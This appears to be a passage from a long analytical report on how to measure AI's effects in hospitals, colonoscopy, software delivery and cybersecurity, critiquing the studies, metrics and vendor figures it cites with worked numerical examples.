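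Other hospitals have used designs that come closer to isolating the effect of the alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units at the New York hospital. Software generated alerts for all the patients, but staff received them for only one group. Because the software identified at-risk patients the same way in both groups, researchers could compare similar patients and estimate the effect of acting on an alert. However, the units were not chosen at random, so differences between their staff could also have affected the results.

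*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated the Epic score at one academic hospital with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Patients one point apart are almost equally sick, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes there is probably due to the alert and the staff's response. The researchers found 10.4 percentage points fewer escalations of care (interval 0.8 to 20.1) but no reduction in deaths, according to The Hospitalist. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the interval is wide because there were few of them.

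Escalations in that study included rapid response calls, so a fall in calls counted as a success. At RWJBarnabas, the system was supposed to work partly by increasing calls. A death is clearly a bad outcome, but a call can mean either that staff acted early or that a patient became dangerously ill, so the number of calls alone cannot show whether patients benefited.

A randomized trial of a different system, which analyses nurses' notes and measurements, suggests that early warnings can save lives. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others. This result makes a benefit at RWJBarnabas more plausible, but it cannot confirm the size of that benefit, because the software and the staff's response were both different.

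### Detection without AI after doctors get used to it

All these studies looked for effects where the AI was in use, but AI may also change how people work when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such an effect at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which the date of the examination decided whether the software was on.

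The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
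| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds ratio, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The detection rate is a well-supported substitute measure, since patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

An evaluation that covered only the months after adoption would compare an adenoma detection rate of 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and conclude that the AI helped. But the doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before adoption, compared with 24.0% across all examinations afterward, with and without AI. If using the AI made doctors less attentive when they worked without it, the control group no longer represented normal care. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect could partly explain why randomized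 trials have found that such software increases detection. The effect would violate the assumption that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

But the fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but in over a third of cases they did not know why the patient had been referred. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each examination. Nobody recorded how long the inspections took, so the study cannot separate the effect of haste from a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible cause.

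Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous type, stayed at 0.06 per examination, so the doctors may mostly have missed less important growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

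Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of similar Polish centres without AI. If detection at such centres had fallen by four points over the same months, difference-in-differences would have put the effect of the AI at −6 − (−4) = −2 points. In a later reply to critics, they described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to find adenomas within three months, and may instead have become less watchful. In a letter to the journal with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors pay less attention to what the tool does reliably and more to other parts of the job. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI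 is absent or wrong. They also suggest that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which would be useful under either interpretation because a combined rate would hide a fall in one of them.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is compatible with a fall to about 23%, but not with a fall as large as the best estimate from Poland. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but afterwards they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse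 than at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the harm would occur mainly in places where doctors have AI for some patients and not for others. But the Norwegian study had no comparison group either, and ordinary learning over the study period could have hidden a loss.

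### Early adopters, simultaneous changes and new versions

Well-run organisations often adopt first. A hospital with good data and enough staff to answer alerts is more likely to install an early-warning system, but would also be more likely to improve without one. Difference-in-differences removes the hospital's initial advantage but not its faster improvement, which is then counted as an effect of the AI.

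Matching helps only if some non-adopters resemble the adopters. He and colleagues present it as a strength that their model distinguished the two groups well, scoring 0.83 to 0.91. The score is the chance that the model gives a random adopter a higher probability of adopting than a random non-adopter, so guessing would score 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues' models scored 0.92 to 0.99. Scores this high also mean that few non-adopters looked like adopters, which may be why 117 of the projects with an earlier AI editor had to share 73 controls. Matching also cannot balance unrecorded differences, such as the skill of a project's developers.

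Adoption bias can also arise when an organisation adopts a system after unusually bad results. Suppose a hospital's death rate varies by chance around 20%, and its managers buy an AI system after a year at 23%. The rate will probably fall back towards 20% whether or not the system works. A longer record from before adoption would show that the bad year was unusual.

Organisations also tend to change several things at once, because managers who buy an AI system often want to reorganise the work around it. A comparison group removes the effect of a change that reaches everyone, such as a mild flu season, but not of one that only the adopters made. At RWJBarnabas, comparison with a matched hospital that had neither the sepsis alert nor the reviews of deaths would not have shown how much each contributed. Starting the AI at different sites on different dates makes it less likely that another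 change coincides with every start, unless each site introduces the whole package at once.

The AI itself may change during a study. Cursor gained its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, while projects were still joining He and colleagues' sample. The researchers found similar results when they analysed earlier and later adopters separately. But 262 of the 806 projects adopted Cursor in March 2025, and the data end that August, so the estimate for the sixth month after adoption comes entirely from projects that started earlier, many of them with an older version. An apparent change in the effect over time can therefore partly reflect differences in the projects and tool versions included in each month's average.

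## Failure rates in software delivery records and surveys

Companies that run software for customers log when they released each change, whether it broke anything and how long the repair took. These records come closer to measuring failures than code warnings and complexity scores do. Several reports from 2025 and 2026 use such records, or surveys of the people who work with them, and conclude that software delivery has become less stable as AI use has grown.

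### DORA's five measures

Many companies measure software delivery with definitions from DORA, a research programme that published its first study in 2014 and has belonged to Google since 2018. *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) lists five measures, all concerning deployments, which are releases of new code to a live system.

| Measure | Definition | DORA's group |
|---|---|---|
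| Change lead time | Time from saving a change in the project's records to its release | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments in a given period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to an incident | Instability |

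Until 2024, DORA had four measures and grouped recovery time with the change failure rate under "stability". According to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), the change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other measures even in the first study. DORA's researchers came to think that it reflected how much repair work a team had to do. They added the rework rate to test this idea, and also moved recovery time to the throughput group.

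The new groups are based on which measures rise and fall together, so they don't neatly separate speed from harm. Lead time and deployment frequency describe only speed. Recovery time also describes harm, because users lose more service in a longer outage. The change failure rate and the rework rate are closer to measuring harm, but they give a fault that affects 50 people the same weight as one that affects a million. Since 2023, recovery time has excluded failures that no software change caused, such as a power cut at a data centre. None of the five measures records how many hours of service users lost.

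### The 2025 survey

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Stephens (2025) quotes its main estimate in *DORA 2025*, an analysis for the research firm RedMonk, which has Google as a client. According to that estimate, if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher throughput, better code and better products, but also more instability. In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with lower throughput. That association reversed in 2025, but the one with instability remained.

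DORA reports the effects in standard deviations, on a chart whose scale ends at 0.2. An effect of 0.1 would move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Instability had the second-largest association with AI use, after people's sense of their own effectiveness, but a company can't tell from these units how many more failures to expect.

All of these findings rest on respondents' own reports of their AI use and their team's results, and METR's experiments found that programmers can be badly wrong about what AI does for them. Enthusiasm for AI might lead heavy users to report better results of every kind. Enthusiasm does not easily explain why they reported more instability, so this finding is more credible than the favourable ones. Confounding could still explain it. For example, a team with an ageing, fragile system may adopt AI because it is behind on its work, and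 would have had more failures anyway.

DORA expects the instability to be temporary, as teams learn to review and test a larger volume of code. The survey can't confirm this, because it didn't follow the same teams over time.

### Assumptions in the return-on-investment report

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) offers a calculator that converts such effects into money. Its example is an imaginary company with 500 technical staff, and DORA calls the result a "high-uncertainty estimate". The company makes 50 deployments a year before it adopts AI and 56 afterwards. The change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, and each failure lasts four hours at a cost of $100,000 an hour:

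before AI: 50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,000,000

with AI: 56 × 0.06 × 4 × $100,000 = $1,344,000

The extra failures cost $344,000 a year, of which $120,000 comes from more deployments and $224,000 from the higher failure rate. The survey supports the direction of the rise but not its size, because nobody observed a company whose failure rate went from 5% to 6%.

The failures have little effect on the calculator's result, a 39% return in the first year. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the assumption that AI saves staff 12.5% of their time, which DORA values at $11 million. If AI saved less than about 8.8% of their time, the imaginary company would lose money in its first year. METR's results for late 2025 were compatible with savings above or below that figure.

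### Five failures or twelve

Suppose a team makes 100 deployments a month, and 5% of them fail. A year after adopting AI, it makes 200 a month, and 6% fail. Monthly failures have risen from 5 to 12. If the rate had stayed at 5%, there would still have been 10 failures, so most of the increase comes from the team deploying more often.

The harm to users also depends on how many people each failure affects and for how long. Assume that every failure interrupts service for 1,000 people and that repairs took two hours before AI:

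| Invented example | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 deployments | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Failures per month | 5 | 12 | +140% |
| User-hours lost per month, if repairs still take two hours | 10,000 | 24,000 | +140% |
| User-hours lost per month, if repairs now take 30 minutes | 10,000 | 6,000 | −40% |

The same team has become slightly worse, much worse or considerably better, depending on the measure. The rate per deployment is the right one for judging whether releases have become riskier. Customers experience the lost hours, and benefit from successful releases only if those contain something useful. A single large outage can also outweigh everything else in the table. If one of the 12 failures cuts off 50,000 people for four hours, the loss is 200,000 user-hours.

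Even the rate per deployment can mislead if the size of deployments changes. Suppose each code change has a 0.5% chance of causing a failure and a deployment contains ten changes. The chance that the deployment fails is:

1 − 0.995^10 = 4.9%

If the team starts to release 13 changes at a time, the chance rises to 6.3%, although no individual change has become riskier. AI could cause this if developers wrote more code but their company kept the same release schedule.

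### Checking the Faros figures

Incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%, according to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells software that tracks engineering work, and it analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, by 7ynk3r, attributes both figures to DORA's return-on-investment report, but neither appears there.

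The exact figures are 242.7% and 57.9%, and they don't fit together if they describe the same teams. Incidents per pull request equal incidents divided by pull requests, so the number of merged pull requests must have changed by a factor of:

1.579 / 3.427 = 0.46

That would be a fall of 54%. But Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. All three figures could be true of the same teams only if those teams had lost about 60% of their developers.

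The way Faros calculated changes offers a more likely explanation. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use with the two quarters with the highest, and worked out a percentage change. Its methodology does not explain how it combined the teams. If it averaged their percentages, a few teams that merged very little could have dominated the result, as in this invented example:

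| Invented example | Merged changes | Incidents | Incidents per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 → 200 (+100%) | 10 → 12 (+20%) | 0.10 → 0.06 (−40%) |
| Team B | 100 → 40 (−60%) | 10 → 20 (+100%) | 0.10 → 0.50 (+400%) |
| Average of the two percentages | +20% | +60% | +180% |
| Both teams' totals | 200 → 240 (+20%) | 20 → 32 (+60%) | 0.10 → 0.13 (+33%) |

The last two rows describe the same events, but the rise in incidents per change is 180% in one and 33% in the other. The Faros figures may also come from different sets of teams, because Faros required data from only six companies for each measure.

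Dividing Faros' increase in monthly incidents by its increase in merged pull requests gives a rise of about 36% in incidents per pull request (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36). Pull requests also grew 51% larger, so incidents per line of changed code would have fallen by about 10%. These calculations are crude, since they combine averages from possibly different teams and assume a constant number of developers, but whether the incident rate rose or fell depends on whether it is measured per pull request or per line. Faros plans to examine whether the rise in incidents persists after accounting for pull request size.

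The report also states that the "probability" of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats the claim but then corrects it, calling the figure "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents.

Faros describes no comparison group, so this is a before-and-after comparison. AI use grew during the two years, so the quarters with low use mostly came first. A company that gained customers or began to log incidents more carefully over the same period would also have recorded more incidents. Faros published only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which tends to leave out small effects and exaggerate the rest. Still, several measures worsened together. Bugs per pull request rose by 29%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Reliability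 plausibly declined at these companies, but the records can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

Faros and DORA also disagree about which teams are at risk. DORA concludes from its survey that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses, helping well-run teams and harming badly run ones. Faros found that teams with strong engineering practices deteriorated as much as the others, and argues that surveys miss problems developers have not yet noticed. Incident logs are better evidence of failures than developers' memories, but well-run teams may also log incidents more thoroughly, which could hide an advantage.

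### Failed builds at CircleCI

CircleCI sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (CircleCI, 2026) analysed 28.7 million workflows (automated runs of this service) from September 2025. On the main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams usually release, 70.8% of workflows succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years.

That is a failure rate of 29%, nearly six times the 5% in DORA's calculator. But DORA's rate covers changes that went wrong after release, whereas a failed workflow usually means that a test caught a problem before release. A team that writes stricter tests may therefore have more failed workflows and fewer outages, and CircleCI acknowledges that failures at this stage "aren't always negative". However, they do delay work, and the typical team took 72 minutes to get from a failed workflow back to a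 successful one, 13% longer than a year earlier.

The report's headline figure is a 59% rise in average throughput, but the median team's throughput rose by just 4%. Throughput here means the number of workflows run per day, so unlike DORA's measures it can rise without more releases. The median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches, where developers work on changes before merging them, and 7% fewer on the main branch. CircleCI interprets this as AI producing code faster than teams can check and merge it. That is plausible, but CircleCI inferred AI's role from the trend and did not measure which teams used it. CircleCI also sells tools for checking and merging code.

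According to CircleCI, the top 5% of teams avoided this problem and ran 26% more workflows on the main branch. But their workflows lasted an average of six seconds, which is too short for most useful tests, so Bowley doubts in *More code, less delivery* that these teams show what successful use of AI looks like.

In a July update, CircleCI reported that the main-branch success rate had recovered to 76.7% in March 2026. The two samples used slightly different rules, so part of the change may be artificial. But if AI-written code were steadily making software harder to integrate, the rate should have kept falling as AI use grew.

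### Blaming one outage on AI-written code

Suppose an online shop goes down on a busy Saturday. Engineers trace the fault to a database query that AI wrote three months earlier, which worked until traffic doubled. A colleague had approved the query, nobody had tested it under heavy load, and the alarm that should have warned the team was switched off. The query was part of the cause, but saying that AI caused the outage implies that the outage would not have happened if a person had written the query. A hurried programmer might have written the same one.

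The question is easier to answer for many outages together, provided that the company knows how much of its code AI wrote. Suppose 75% of outages involve AI-written changes. If AI wrote 60% of all changes, they fail at twice the rate of the others:

(0.75 / 0.60) / (0.25 / 0.40) = 2

If AI wrote 75% of all changes, the two rates are equal. Even a doubled rate might reflect the kind of work developers give AI.

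The share of code written by AI is hard to establish. Faros calls AI the main author of code at the companies it studied, partly because developers now accept 60% of the code that AI generates. But that percentage leaves out the code people wrote themselves. If AI suggests 100 lines, and a developer accepts 60 and then types another 500, AI has written about 11% of the result. Developers and AI also rewrite each other's code. A company that wants to compare failure rates would do best to record whether AI wrote each change when it is merged, because engineers who trace the origin of code after an outage may look harder for AI involvement than they would in code that works.

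### When teams are rewarded for a measure

A target for the change failure rate can lead teams to lower the rate without improving anything for users. Suppose managers promise a bonus to teams that keep the rate below 3%. A team with 5 failures in 100 deployments splits every deployment in two. It now has 5 failures in 200 deployments, a rate of 2.5%, but its users have as many outages as before. Agents make this easier because they can divide a change into small pieces with almost no extra work.

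Splitting work into smaller changes can also be an improvement. Harvey recommends small changes because they are easier to understand and repair, so a lower failure rate may reflect either better practice or a larger number of changes in the denominator. A team might also lower the rate in harmful ways, such as leaving a fault in place until the next planned release so that the repair does not count as an emergency, or avoiding a risky change that its customers need.

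This is another example of Goodhart's law, which Harvey cites when warning companies against targets such as several deployments a day for every application. Harvey advises them to use several measures that are in tension with each other, and to track one application over time instead of ranking teams. Stephens describes how many companies instead treated DORA's old performance tiers, from "low" to "elite", as a scorecard, although DORA had derived the tiers afresh each year from patterns in the survey answers. DORA abandoned the tiers in 2025.

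Lost user-hours are harder to manipulate. Splitting a deployment does not change them, and postponing a repair increases them. But a team could improve its score by narrowing the definition of an outage, so someone outside the team should count the lost hours.

### When more failures are worth it

A company may reasonably accept more failures if it ships much more useful software. DORA's calculator assumes that the company releases six extra features a year, that a third of them succeed and that each success raises revenue by 0.5%. The extra features bring in $990,000, and the extra failures cost $344,000. A feature is therefore worth $165,000 on average and a failure costs $400,000, so the company makes a net gain if it ships at least five extra features for every two extra failures.

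That conclusion depends heavily on what a feature is worth. DORA suggests that each successful feature adds between 0.01% and 1% of revenue. At 0.1%, the six features would bring in $198,000, less than the failures cost. DORA calls the link between deployments and revenue "speculative". A team may also deploy more often without delivering more useful software, particularly if it has split the same work into smaller deployments or uses many of them to repair earlier ones.

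The argument also holds only if the benefits can make up for the harm. A shopping site can refund its customers and undo a faulty release within minutes. If a hospital's prescribing software shows the wrong dose, a nurse may give it to a patient before anyone notices, and a quick repair will not help that patient. The people who are harmed may also gain nothing from the new features.

Rare disasters may also be missing from the records a company uses to make its decision. Suppose one failure in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage. This adds $1 million to the expected cost of each failure, more than twice the $400,000 in DORA's example. But a team with 12 failures a month would have such a disaster only about once in seven years, so its records for a typical year would show only minor failures and a healthy profit.

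For systems like these, it makes more sense to set a tolerable number of dangerous failures and let that limit the pace of change. An operator that accepts at most five a year can make 100 deployments a year if 5% of them fail dangerously. If AI raises that rate to 6%, the operator can make only 83, even if its developers can now write code faster.

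## Breach surveys and the attempt to count prevented breaches

A security team that buys AI wants to know how many breaches the AI prevented, but it cannot count them as a software team counts outages, because they did not happen. The best-known figures on security AI come from surveys of organisations that had a breach. They cover how long breaches lasted and how much they cost, but not whether AI made them less common.

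### Why a blocked attack is not a prevented breach

In the notation used earlier, an AI system prevents a breach when Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, meaning that the breach would have happened without the AI and did not happen with it. Security software can record that it blocked an attack, but not whether the attack would otherwise have succeeded, because another defence might have stopped it or the attacker might have made a mistake.

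Suppose that an AI filter blocks 10,000 phishing emails a month, which are messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords. The company's old filter would have caught 9,800 of them. Of the 200 that got through, 2% would have led someone to enter a password. A second login check would have stopped three-quarters of the resulting break-ins, and one in ten of the rest would have become a breach:

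200 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1 breaches a month

The filter blocks 120,000 emails a year and prevents about one breach. The company's logs contain only the number of blocked emails. The number of prevented breaches is the product of several guesses, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimate.

Some prevented breaches leave no blocked attack to count. A criminal may notice that a company is well defended and attack another one instead. The first company benefits, but the total number of breaches stays the same. This can also distort comparisons between companies that use AI and companies that don't. If each group would have had ten breaches, and AI diverts two from the first group to the second, the counts become 8 and 12, and AI appears to have prevented four breaches although it prevented none overall.

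Security teams therefore rely on measures that are easier to collect, but each of them can move in the wrong direction:

| Measure | How it can improve without better security | How it can worsen when security improves |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | The software raises more false alarms for staff to close | A better detector raises fewer false alarms |
| Attacks blocked | Attackers send more attacks that would have failed anyway | Attackers give up and go elsewhere |
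| Time to detect an attack | The software spots easy attacks sooner and still misses hard ones | The software begins to catch slow, well-hidden attacks |
| Dwell time | Criminals reveal themselves sooner to demand a ransom | Staff find an intruder who has been inside for years |
| Cost per breach | The company has more small breaches | The company has fewer small breaches |

Dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside a network before being detected, is probably the most useful of these, because an intruder with less time can usually steal less. But it can be measured only for intruders who are detected. If a company detects ten intrusions after 20 days each, its average dwell time is 20 days. If a new AI tool also detects two intruders who have been inside for 400 days each, the average rises to 83 days, even though the company is now safer.

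Scott (2025) argues in *Counting the Costs* that governments should measure harm itself, including financial losses, disrupted operations and physical damage. Scott describes how US auditors criticised the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for having no outcome measures. The White House office responsible replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". The strategy's implementation plan tracked only whether agencies had enacted and funded each policy.

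### IBM's comparison of breached organisations

IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study is among the most widely quoted sources on the value of security AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews staff at organisations that recently had a breach, and IBM sponsors the work and analyses the data. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost at $4.99 million across 602 organisations, whose breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the figures for organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security, which made up 36% of the sample, and for those that used none:

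| | Extensive use | No use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a breach | $4.00 million | $5.93 million | −$1.93 million |
| Average time to identify and contain it | 215 days | 280 days | −65 days |

All 602 organisations had a breach. If AI had prevented every breach at some other company, that company would not be in the study. What an organisation can expect to lose depends on two things:

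expected loss = chance of a breach × average cost of a breach

IBM's study measures the cost per breach but not the likelihood of having one. The average breach cost extensive users $4.00 million and non-users $5.93 million, a 33% difference. If extensive users were 48% more likely than non-users to have a breach, the two groups would have about the same expected loss per organisation. If they were half as likely, their expected loss would be 66% lower. The study cannot distinguish between these cases.

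The average cost can even move in the opposite direction to the total harm, as in this invented example:

| Invented example | Breaches | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Ten at $1 million, ten at $9 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| AI stops all the small ones | Ten at $9 million | $90 million | $9 million |
| AI stops half the large ones | Ten at $1 million, five at $9 million | $55 million | $3.7 million |
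| AI lets in 20 more small ones | Thirty at $1 million, ten at $9 million | $120 million | $3 million |

The average is highest in a case where AI helped and lowest in the one where it did harm. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the previous edition covered only breaches with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records, leaving out very small and very large ones. A study with those limits cannot show whether AI prevents breaches that affect millions of people.

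### How much of the saving speed could explain

IBM attributes the saving largely to speed. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough check. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million, a difference of $1.33 million. The overall average was $4.99 million, so about half the breaches must fall in each group. The average breach lasted 247 days. Since the shorter breaches lasted less than 200 days, the longer ones must have averaged more than 293, so the two groups' average durations differ by at least 93 days.

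A gap of at least 93 days therefore goes with a difference of $1.33 million. If cost rises steadily with time, the 65 days that separate extensive users from non-users would account for at most:

$1.33 million × 65 / 93 = $0.93 million

That is less than half of the $1.93 million. The rest could come from AI reducing costs in other ways, such as limiting what an intruder can reach, or from differences between the organisations unrelated to AI. Even the $0.93 million is uncertain, because a complicated breach may both take longer to contain and cost more for other reasons.

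Figures from India suggest that AI may help organisations identify breaches faster but not contain them faster. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports that extensive users of AI identified breaches in 175 days, compared with 236 for non-users, but then took 81 days to contain them, compared with 75. If India's share of the sample was the same as in 2025, each group had only about 17 organisations, so the difference in containment could easily be due to chance.

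### Richer companies and a seller's figures

Emerging Europe points out that IBM's study does not control for how well developed an organisation's security programme is. Companies with large security budgets can afford AI, but also experienced staff, backups and regular emergency drills, all of which could make a breach cheaper.

IBM's 2025 figures show how much this could matter. Organisations with little or no shortage of security skills had an average breach cost of $3.65 million, while those with a severe shortage paid $5.22 million. That difference of $1.57 million is nearly as large as the one for AI, and organisations with enough skilled staff are probably better able to install AI and act on its alerts. The same edition gives three more comparisons:

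- Organisations that made heavy use of insights from AI or machine learning paid $1.05 million less than those that made little or no use of them.
- Those that built security checks into software development paid $1.13 million less.
- Those that relied heavily on systems for collecting and analysing security logs paid $0.92 million less.

These differences and the one for skills add up to $4.67 million, more than that year's average breach cost of $4.44 million. If each were a separate effect, the expected cost of a breach would be negative for a company with all four advantages. The differences must overlap, presumably because many well-run organisations have all four.

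Changes from year to year are weak evidence of AI's effect because Ponemon recruits different organisations each time. When the average cost of a breach fell by 9% in 2025, IBM credited faster containment with the help of AI. By the same reasoning, the 12% rise in 2026 counts against AI, since the share of extensive users grew from 32% to 36%. Extensive users also took longer to identify and contain a breach than in the previous edition (215 days against 204), while non-users were slightly faster (280 against 284).

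IBM also sells security software, and its wording claims more than its data support. The 2026 announcement says companies that used AI and automation had "cut breach costs". IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) cites the saving as evidence that AI is "a core control mechanism for limiting business impact and financial exposure". The trade publication SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) tells managers that a specific number supports the case for a return on investment. Even if AI caused the whole difference, a company would save $1.93 million only if it had a breach. With a 5% chance of one each year, the expected saving would be about $97,000 a year, which may be less than the software costs.

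IBM's commercial interest doesn't make the data wrong, and its reports disclose some of the weaknesses. The 2025 edition states that the costs are partly extrapolated, that the sample probably favours organisations with more mature security programmes, and that confidence intervals cannot be applied to the results because the sampling was not scientific. We therefore can't estimate how much of the $1.93 million might be due to chance.

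### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

If no single measure is reliable, several together may be more informative. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, propose a framework for judging whether defenders across the whole internet are gaining on attackers. They sort measures into three categories and ask what each should look like if defenders were winning:

| Category | What defenders should see if they are winning | Some of the evidence in 2025 |
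|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers need harder methods, and defenders find them sooner | Dwell time in cases handled by the security firm Mandiant fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Vulnerability | Software has fewer serious flaws, and companies fix them faster | The median time to fix serious flaws found by the testing firm Cobalt fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Incidents become rarer and less costly | Since 2008, the typical firm has become 3.7 times as likely to have an incident, and the median loss has grown 15-fold, according to the research firm Cyentia |

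The first two categories are process and substitute measures. The third covers outcomes, which have mostly worsened. Healey and Jain conclude that progress on threats and vulnerabilities has not yet reduced the damage.

One reason could be that companies now depend on computers for far more of their work, so the same kind of intrusion does more harm than it did in 2008. In that case, losses might have grown even faster without better defences. Healey and Jain suggest another reason, which is that pressure from defenders may drive weak criminal groups out of business and leave fewer but more dangerous ones. Companies may also report incidents that they once kept quiet.

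The measures also cover different organisations. Companies that hire Mandiant or Cobalt take security seriously enough to pay for it, and their progress may not extend to others. Cyentia's data fit this explanation. Since 2008, companies with revenues above $1 billion have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. Some attackers may have moved from large companies to small ones, but the data can't show whether they did.

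Healey and Jain argue that policymakers can be more confident when sources with different data agree. That is true if the sources have different weaknesses. Several security firms that all measure their own customers could agree and still be wrong about everyone else. Sources can also disagree widely. Mandiant reports a dwell time of about 12 days, while the organisations in IBM's 2025 study took an average of 181 days just to identify a breach.

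### More zero-days, good news or bad

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Google observed 97 of them being exploited in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Healey and Jain use this figure to show why a measure needs context.

The pessimistic interpretation is that attackers have become better at finding flaws. The optimistic one is that companies now repair known flaws so quickly that attackers have to use new ones, which are harder to find and more expensive to buy. A third possibility is that attackers did nothing differently and defenders noticed more of what they did. Suppose that attackers use 100 zero-days in one year and defenders detect 60% of them. The next year attackers use 90, and defenders detect 80%:

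first year: 100 × 0.60 = 60 detected

second year: 90 × 0.80 = 72 detected

The count rises by 20% while the true number falls by 10%.

Other measures can help choose between these interpretations. Healey and Jain note that the total number of flaws under attack has stayed fairly steady since 2017, while the share that were zero-days rose from about 62% in 2020 to 70% in 2023. The price of zero-days has also risen. Both increases fit the idea that old flaws have become less useful to attackers. But the price could also have risen because more buyers want zero-days, and the share depends on what defenders detect.

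The speed of attacks is just as ambiguous. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as a positive sign, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. But if a company needs a month to install a patch, attackers are likely to exploit the flaw first.

### The picture in 2026

Newer data make the optimistic interpretation harder to defend. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by using stolen login details in only 13%. This looks like progress in Healey and Jain's framework, because defenders want to force attackers to break in rather than log in.

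But defenders also fell behind on repairs. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the software flaws on a US government list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers may have turned to software flaws because so many were left open, not because stolen passwords had stopped working.

The lower repair rate doesn't necessarily mean that security teams did less. The typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. If it had 100 in the first year and 150 in the second, the number fixed would be:

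first year: 100 × 0.38 = 38

second year: 150 × 0.26 = 39

The teams would have done the same amount of work while the number of unrepaired flaws grew from 62 to 111. This calculation is crude because it applies an overall repair rate to a typical organisation, but it shows why a repair rate is a poor measure of a team's performance when the workload is changing.

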